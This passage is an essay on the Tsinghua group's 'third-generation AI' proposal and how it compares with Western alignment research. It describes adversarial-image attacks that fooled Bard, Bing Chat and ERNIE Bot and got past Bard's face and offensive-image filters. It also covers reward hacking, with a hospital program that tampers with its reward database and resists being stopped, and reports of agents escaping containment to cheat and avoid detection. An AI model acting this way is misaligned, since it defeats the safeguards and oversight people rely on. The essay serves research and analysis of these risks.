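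RealAI presents itself as a specialist in the defects that the 2020 paper describes. According to *Beijing Youth Daily* (北京青年报, 2026), its chief executive, Tian Tian, positions it as an AI safety company, while most AI firms are pursuing accuracy and new applications. The newspaper lists problems that have come with large models, including invented facts, bias, leaked data and injected malicious instructions. RealAI works on attack and defence, and has built a "red team" model that probes mainstream large models for weaknesses.

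In July 2026 RealAI completed two funding rounds worth several hundred million yuan in total, Ke Yang (可杨, 2026) reported for *National Business Daily*. The investors include a seed fund of Tsinghua alumni and a trade fund of the state-owned China Merchants Group. The company plans to spend the money mainly on "safe and trustworthy" large-model systems, and hopes to open a market for large models in critical business operations.

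A firm like this benefits when customers worry about AI, but it also needs them to keep buying AI. Zhang's public position, that AI has serious security flaws and that China must press ahead anyway, serves both interests. This doesn't show that he is insincere, and the experiments on altered pictures can be judged on their results. But his repeated warnings and the company's marketing should not count as two independent signs of concern.

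### What the Tsinghua group did next

The group's later research is a better guide to the programme than the speeches are. In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023), Dong, Chen and colleagues, including Zhu and Su, repeated the Alps attack on systems that combine a language model with vision. Because they could not inspect the internal workings of Google's chatbot Bard, they altered pictures to fool image networks and other models that they could inspect, then tested whether the altered pictures would fool Bard too.

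Bard described 22% of the altered pictures wrongly. The same method succeeded 26% of the time against Microsoft's Bing Chat and 86% of the time against ERNIE Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu. The group also bypassed two of Bard's protections, which detected faces and offensive images.

These numbers are direct evidence on whether knowledge makes a machine robust. A large language model holds far more knowledge about mountains, dogs and their usual surroundings than any expert system did, yet the attack still often worked. Zhang and colleagues could reasonably reply that knowledge must guide perception itself, whereas the language model in these systems mostly works with whatever the image network passes on. But their proposal then depends on the raising step, which is unfinished.

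The group then tested models more broadly. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), by Yichi Zhang, Huang and colleagues, introduced MultiTrust, a set of 32 tasks covering truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. They ran it on 21 models that accept both text and pictures. Even commercial models had trouble with visually confusing images and remained open to attack. Pairing a text question with an irrelevant picture could make a model more likely to reveal private information or show bias. Unlike the failure in the Alps case, this one requires no carefully computed noise in the picture.

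Two projects from 2025 tried to fix such weaknesses in language models. STAIR trains a model to analyse the risks of a request step by step before answering. The method generates many chains of reasoning, scores their steps for safety and helpfulness, and trains the model to prefer the better ones. RealSafe-R1 started from smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 explicit instructions on when to refuse, collected 15,000 examples of its reasoning under those instructions, and trained the smaller models on these examples.

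Both projects use human judgement about what is harmful in training, so one could call them combinations of knowledge and data. But neither has a separate layer of symbols or a logical rule that constrains the final answer. The researchers turned the guidance into more training material for a neural network, which is closest to the single-space model. This was also common practice across the industry, so the group kept the 2020 paper's goals but largely adopted the industry's methods.

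### How far the idea spread

The clearest evidence that the idea survived is Zhang's September 2026 talk, in which he repeated the three generations and the four elements almost exactly six years after the paper appeared. RealAI also uses part of the vocabulary when it calls its systems "safe and trustworthy". The idea has persisted, but the people and institutions that started it could have kept repeating it without persuading anyone else.

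There is less evidence that others have used the idea. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) says that AI needs a "dual drive" of data and knowledge, names the same four elements, and gives much the same reasons, including fragile algorithms and poor interpretability. However, it credits the point to Nie and colleagues (2023) and to Wang and Wang (2024), and it divides the history of AI differently. Its "third wave" is deep learning from the 2010s onwards, including large language models, which Zhang and colleagues would mostly place in the second generation. The four elements match closely enough to suggest a common origin, but the passage does not trace them to Tsinghua.

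Other Chinese scientists have reached similar conclusions with no visible connection to the Tsinghua proposal. Li Guojie, a member of one of China's national academies, argued in July 2026 that Transformers, the networks behind language models, were unlikely to produce true general intelligence on their own. *21st Century Business Herald* (21世纪经济报道, 2026) reports that he named trustworthy AI and Chinese-made computing power as the current priorities.

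In *Science and Technology Daily*, Wang Chun (王春, 2026) argues that systems based on statistical prediction can never be fully accurate and may need physical and logical laws as a new foundation. This is close to the 2020 thesis, but Wang does not mention Zhang. Wang credits He Jifeng, a computer scientist at East China Normal University, with proposing "trustworthy AI" in 2017. He Jifeng wants developers to build in safety from the start, using alignment techniques and formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets its specification.

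Government documents also used much of the paper's language before it appeared. In 2020, China's Ministry of Science and Technology (科技部) issued guidelines for 22 research tasks with a planned budget of 560 million yuan. Under the first task, the guidelines say that neural networks depend on many labelled examples, have poor robustness and adaptability, and are insufficiently explainable. The task is to develop new networks with memory and sparse coding, both of which the Tsinghua paper also discusses. Another task covers defences against malicious inputs, and one on financial risk includes prediction "driven by a mix of data and knowledge" (translated from the Chinese).

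A January 2020 draft of the guidelines already contained this wording, about six months before the journal received the paper, so Zhang and colleagues cannot have introduced these phrases into state research policy with their article. Zhang's earlier work might have influenced the guidelines, or he and the officials might have drawn on the same discussions, but the documents do not show which.

Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that senior leaders had already spoken for years of making AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". The context suggested that they mostly meant national security and Chinese control over the technology, not the technical safety of the systems. Sheehan attributes much of the later shift towards concern about catastrophic risk to elite scientists, especially Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who also works at Tsinghua. Sheehan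 does not name Zhang Bo among these scientists.

In January 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a government research institute, published a report on AI safety governance that likewise builds on the institute's own 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI and later reports.

Chinese officials and Zhang can both describe their aim as *anquan*, but the word can also cover very different requirements. Alex Colville of the China Media Project (2025) examined official standards that require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions monthly. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Some of the other risks match international concerns, but testing for forbidden political content has little to do with testing whether a slight change to a picture makes a network misclassify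 it.

In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should become a "trusted tool" for humanity, the closest resemblance to the Tsinghua proposal at the top of government. Fang Hongqing (方红庆, 2026), a philosopher at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, took up the phrase in *Guangming Daily*. He argues that a list of virtues such as safety, reliability and transparency does not explain why they make a system trustworthy. In his account, a trustworthy system must be competent at a particular task under stated conditions, and its competence must match the legitimate purposes people have given it. Fang does not discuss third-generation AI, but his criticism applies to the 2020 paper, which lists desired qualities with little explanation of how they relate.

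Xi also spoke of "loss of control" (失控). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), calls this his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI. She thinks he probably meant systems going wrong, and that his reference to "inherent" risks may mean he was worried about flaws in the models themselves. That worry would be closer to Zhang's concerns at Wuzhen, but she cautions that the speech does not clearly show concern about alignment as international researchers understand it.

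In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group explains the new emphasis differently. In her view, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem when Chinese models lagged. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, China's leaders have more reason to show that they share international concerns, particularly in countries where they want people to adopt Chinese AI. Scientists like Zhang may also have contributed, but Lu's explanation accounts for the timing better than a paper published six years earlier.

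## How the proposal compares with Western accounts of alignment

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The 2020 paper comes closest to the subject in its passage on reinforcement learning. There Zhang and colleagues define the best policy, or strategy, as the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards:

π* = arg max V^π(s), where V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …].

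Here s is the situation the program starts in, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards it collects at each step while following policy π. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula takes the rewards as given, while alignment researchers ask what happens when the rewards don't match what people want.

Zhang and colleagues do not list badly chosen rewards among the open problems of reinforcement learning. The problem is easy to miss in Go, their main success story, because the rules define winning exactly and winning is all anyone wants from a Go program.

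### One medical system, three failures

A hospital program that reads chest scans and decides which patients to refer to a cancer specialist might miss a tumour it would otherwise detect if someone added faint noise to the scan. This is the same kind of failure as in the Alps photograph example, and third-generation AI is meant to prevent it.

Now suppose nobody interferes and the program reads every scan as well as anyone could. The hospital gives it 1 point for each referral the specialist confirms and takes away 1 point for each false alarm. Out of 100 patients, ten have obvious tumours and ten have doubtful shadows, four of which are cancer. Referring all 20 earns 14 − 6 = 8 points. Referring only the obvious cases earns 10, so the program does that and sends four people with cancer home.

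The hospital then adds a penalty of 5 points for each missed cancer, applied when the cancer is discovered two years later. If each step is a month and γ is 0.9, the penalty is multiplied by 0.9²⁴, or about 0.08. The four missed cancers then subtract 4 × 5 × 0.08 = 1.6 points, and referring only the obvious cases still scores higher, 8.4 to 8. With γ at 0.99, the same penalty would subtract 15.7 points and the program would refer everyone. Better perception would not change the program's choice in either case, because its estimate that four in ten of the doubtful shadows are cancer is already correct.

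Explainability helps here. If the original program reported that it sent home anyone with less than a 50% chance of cancer, a doctor would object at once. The explanation exposes the bad measure, but people still have to notice the problem and find a better measure.

Finally, an insurer might run the program and order it to refuse referrals for patients whose treatment would be expensive. The program would read the scans correctly and do what its operator wants. Robustness would only make it carry out the order more reliably. An explanation might serve as evidence in court, if the insurer disclosed it. Zhang later looked to law and public opinion to address misuse, and Western researchers have not found a purely technical answer either. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian deep-learning pioneer, told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

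### When a more capable system is a worse one

The gamed measure is an example of what Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call goal misspecification in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), in which the training objective does not capture what people intend. They distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation, in which the objective is right but the system learns something else. In their example, a program in a video game received a reward only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the end.

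The coin case is much closer to the Tsinghua group's concerns. A network that learns "end of the level" instead of "coin" resembles one that learns a fragment of a bird's head instead of "bird". In both cases, the training data did not separate what the network learned from what it was meant to learn. Knowledge about coins might help the program distinguish the coin from the end of the level. So the proposal has something to offer on one part of alignment, although Zhang and colleagues discuss only mistakes in recognition, not mistakes about what to pursue.

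Misspecification is harder for them, because it can get worse as a system improves. Bengio and colleagues compare an advanced program to a bear trained with fish. A cub does tricks for the fish, but a grown bear can take the fish from the trainer's hands. The hospital program would do the equivalent by changing the database that records confirmed referrals. They argue that, under fairly mild assumptions, a program maximizes its expected long-term reward by tampering in this way and preventing anyone from stopping it, though a weak program would never find this policy.

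Their full scenario, in which such a program disempowers humanity, is speculative, but the milder behaviour has already occurred. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. Zhang and colleagues expected a single advance to make AI both more powerful and more secure. That is plausible for the altered scan, but a better planner with the hospital's reward would only find more ways to raise its score.

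### Two older maps of the field

Western researchers had described these problems before 2020. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues listed five: harmful side effects, reward hacking, oversight when human feedback is limited, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. The Tsinghua paper discusses only robustness at length. Its work on learning from few labels is somewhat relevant to oversight because it reduces how much people must check. The paper discusses exploration only as a question of efficient learning and does not mention side effects or reward hacking.

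Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a coarser division in 2018: specification (defining what the system should do), robustness (keeping it working under disturbance) and assurance (being able to monitor and control it). The altered scan is a robustness failure, and the gamed measure is a specification failure. Zhang and colleagues cover robustness and, through explainability, the monitoring half of assurance. They write almost nothing about specification, and nothing about how to interrupt or override a running system.

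Whether this leaves them outside alignment research depends on how one defines alignment. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) notes that some researchers count robustness as part of alignment and others treat it as a separate safety problem. The gap is more important than the label, and it exists under either definition.

### Can knowledge supply the goal?

Zhang and colleagues could reply that knowledge can include rules. Their symbolic layer could hold the rule "refer every patient with at least a 10% chance of cancer", and the hospital program would then refer all ten doubtful cases. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) supports a modest form of this reply. A system with a causal model of its actions could explain why it expects a particular action to threaten a human value, and knowing an action's effects is part of judging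 whether the action is desirable.

But this is only part of the answer, because the rule works only because somebody had already noticed the problem and chosen 10%. Regularised Bayesian inference, the proposal's clearest method for adding rules, also fits this case poorly. It adjusts the probabilities a system assigns, whereas the fault here is in what the hospital rewards. Its soft rules would also make poor prohibitions, since strong data can override them.

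*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly safety rules become difficult to write. It ranks safety specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. The referral rule is about level 3, a hand-written rule for a limited property. Engineers routinely write such rules for aircraft controllers and medical devices. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is far harder to write, because "harmful" is vague and whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world.

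Level 4 is close to the Tsinghua proposal's dual-space model. It puts logic at the top and uses neural networks to connect human concepts to physical states. It also has the same weak point, because the logic relies on the networks being accurate. If a network wrongly outputs a 2% chance of cancer, the program can apply the referral rule correctly and still send the patient home.

### The closest Western relatives

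The three generations look most like the "three waves" of AI described by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2017 John Launchbury, then a director there, called the waves handcrafted knowledge, statistical learning and contextual adaptation. Third-wave systems would build explanatory models of the situations they meet, which would let them learn from fewer examples and give reasons for their decisions. In 2018 DARPA announced AI Next, a large research campaign on this basis.

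The scheme was known at Tsinghua before the 2020 paper. Tang Jie (唐杰), another computer scientist there, reused a slide labelled 2019 that sets out three generations of AI and cites DARPA. Zhang and colleagues do not cite the agency, and the slide does not show where they got their scheme. Dividing AI's history into symbols, then statistics, then some combination is obvious enough that several people could have thought of it. DARPA's waves have the same gap, since they describe how machines should learn and explain themselves but not what they should aim for.

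Guaranteed safe AI, proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues, uses explicit knowledge and probability, as the Tsinghua design does, but adds a proof about the system's behaviour, or at least a numerical bound on it. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system against both. For the hospital, the specification might allow no more than 1% of patients with cancer to go without a referral. A policy of referring only the obvious cases misses four of 14 cancers, or 29%, so the verifier would reject it however many points it earned.

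Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that, unlike a reward, can be satisfied completely, so that the system has nothing left to optimize once it has done so. They don't require the AI itself to be understandable. An opaque network would qualify if the verifier could show that its outputs were safe, but people would need to understand and trust the world model. This approach gives up some of the explainability that Zhang and colleagues want in exchange for a safety guarantee that the Tsinghua proposal doesn't offer.

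The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe within it remains safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 37% after 1,000 steps. A guarantee based on a model of the hospital that leaves out altered scans would not protect against them. An insurer that writes the specification could also get its own policy certified. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally set the criteria by collective deliberation, but a verifier cannot ensure that this happens.

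Bengio's design, Scientist AI, is the nearest relative in its mathematics, even though the 2020 paper names him as one of five Turing Award winners behind second-generation AI. It has a world model that generates theories, written as logical statements, and an inference machine that uses them to estimate the probability of an answer. A theory gains weight by fitting the data and loses weight for length, so one that takes ten more bits to write down starts out about a thousand times less probable. The prediction averages over all theories:

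p(Y | data) = Σ p(Y | theory) × p(theory | data).

Zhang and colleagues print the same formula, with different letters, in their discussion of Bayesian learning. They also mention the common shortcut of keeping only the most probable hypothesis. In the hospital example, this shortcut can greatly underestimate the risk to the patient. Suppose a shadow has a 60% chance of being a scar and a 40% chance of being a tumour, and that going home leads to serious harm in 1% of scar cases and 70% of tumour cases. The shortcut gives a risk of 1%, while averaging over both hypotheses gives 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 28.6%.

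The two proposals differ over goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control requires intelligence, the means to act, and goals, so they try to remove the goals and restrict the means. Their system answers questions, keeps no memory between them, and has a training objective that doesn't depend on its effects on the world. It could check the plans of other AI systems and block any that are too likely to cause harm. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a machine has to learn some concepts by acting and collecting rewards, which is the kind of training Bengio regards as most dangerous.

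*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from a team Bengio leads, supports his side with a formal argument that a predictor trained in this way can forecast what agents will do without becoming an agent itself. The guarantees cover goals that arise inside the predictor, so someone could still build it into an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which separate software receives a goal and proposes actions, the predictor estimates their consequences, and explicit criteria determine whether to proceed. Someone still has to write those criteria, so much of the specification problem returns, but the predictor at least has no stake in the result, unlike a program rewarded for its referrals.

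### Zhang on control and superintelligence

Zhang has since addressed control more directly. According to translations in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he thinks that machines cannot become intelligent while completely obeying human control, and that "we need to give them a certain degree of freedom and initiative". If he is right, success in building third-generation AI would make the control problem harder. Bengio shares the worry about powerful agents but disagrees with Zhang's premise, and his Scientist AI proposal is a bet that a machine can understand the world very well without any initiative of its own.

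Zhang has also speculated that fully aligning language models with people would require giving them self-awareness, and that this is unnecessary because machine intelligence need not be the same as human intelligence. By alignment he seems to mean, roughly, sharing a human point of view. His claim that alignment requires self-awareness is doubtful if alignment means what Western researchers usually intend. The hospital program needs a better objective, but that objective doesn't require it to be aware of itself. Bengio and colleagues want their system to have no built-in awareness of its own situation, because they see such awareness as an ingredient of dangerous agency.

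Zhang is blunter about superintelligence. He has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness", which the newsletter takes to mean something like long-term goals, awareness of its situation and the ability to plan. He has also said that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines should be restricted and regulated. The 2020 paper offered better design as the route to security, but here he relies on restriction and does not claim that combining knowledge with data would keep such machines under control.

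### Alignment research in China

Both Chinese and Western researchers have worked on robustness and on the goals of AI systems. Western researchers broke the Tsinghua group's image defences, and Chinese researchers have studied the problem of goals, which Zhang and colleagues left out.

Less than a year after the Tsinghua paper, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, Liu Yuqing (刘宇擎) and five colleagues published *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021). They trace the risks of general AI to models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. They propose assessing a system's motivation as well as its ability and behaviour, strictly constraining its basic values during research, and giving it human values before use. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*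 points out that the three sources of risk roughly match assurance, robustness and specification.

*AI Alignment* (Ji et al., 2023), a survey led by Peking University, sets out four objectives: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Controllability means that a system's actions and decisions stay open to human oversight and intervention, and ethicality means that it upholds human norms and values. The Tsinghua proposal covers only the first two objectives, so the survey provides a Chinese account of what the proposal lacks, as an alternative to DeepMind's.

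Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has tried to bring safety and capability together. He presented his "AI-45° Law" in July 2024, according to *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), a promotional piece from the state media service Xinhua Silk Road. Under this law, progress should follow a 45° line over the long term on a graph of safety against performance. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) adds a ladder of methods, from approximate alignment to ways of intervening in a system to systems that reflect on their own behaviour. The last step includes world models that predict an action's consequences, similar to those in guaranteed safe AI.

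The wider field looks similar. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced models, up from about six, and found that alignment was the most common subject. It found relatively little work on interpreting these models, which is one of Zhang's two main aims. Concordia classifies the Tsinghua group's attack on Bard as robustness research. Its newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covers Chinese work on how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves, for instance by judging critiques of an answer instead of the answer itself.

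Ideas and people also move between the two sides. Zhou spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States, and his graph resembles one that METR, an American evaluation group, had published shortly before. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua co-authored the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025), Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University compares Scientist AI with other approaches and reports that many consider it overly idealistic.

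### Is the proposal too vague?

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds much of this Chinese work loosely specified. Huang's paper uses "consciousness" to mean both a human-like ability to learn and a dangerous tendency to evade control. It recommends evolutionary algorithms for instilling human values, then calls that extremely difficult and proposes copying a whole brain instead. The newsletter also finds that Zhou's ladder mostly points to areas of research. One could add that a 45° line means little until someone defines a unit of safety.

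The criticism applies only partly to the 2020 paper. Zhang and colleagues give training objectives for their components, and the group described its defences precisely enough for other researchers to break them. But they are vague about the system as a whole, and give no test that would show whether it was robust or explainable. Guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI are also largely unbuilt, and both depend on world models that nobody yet knows how to make at the necessary scale. However, Dalrymple and colleagues define what a finished system would have to prove, so a critic could tell whether they had succeeded.
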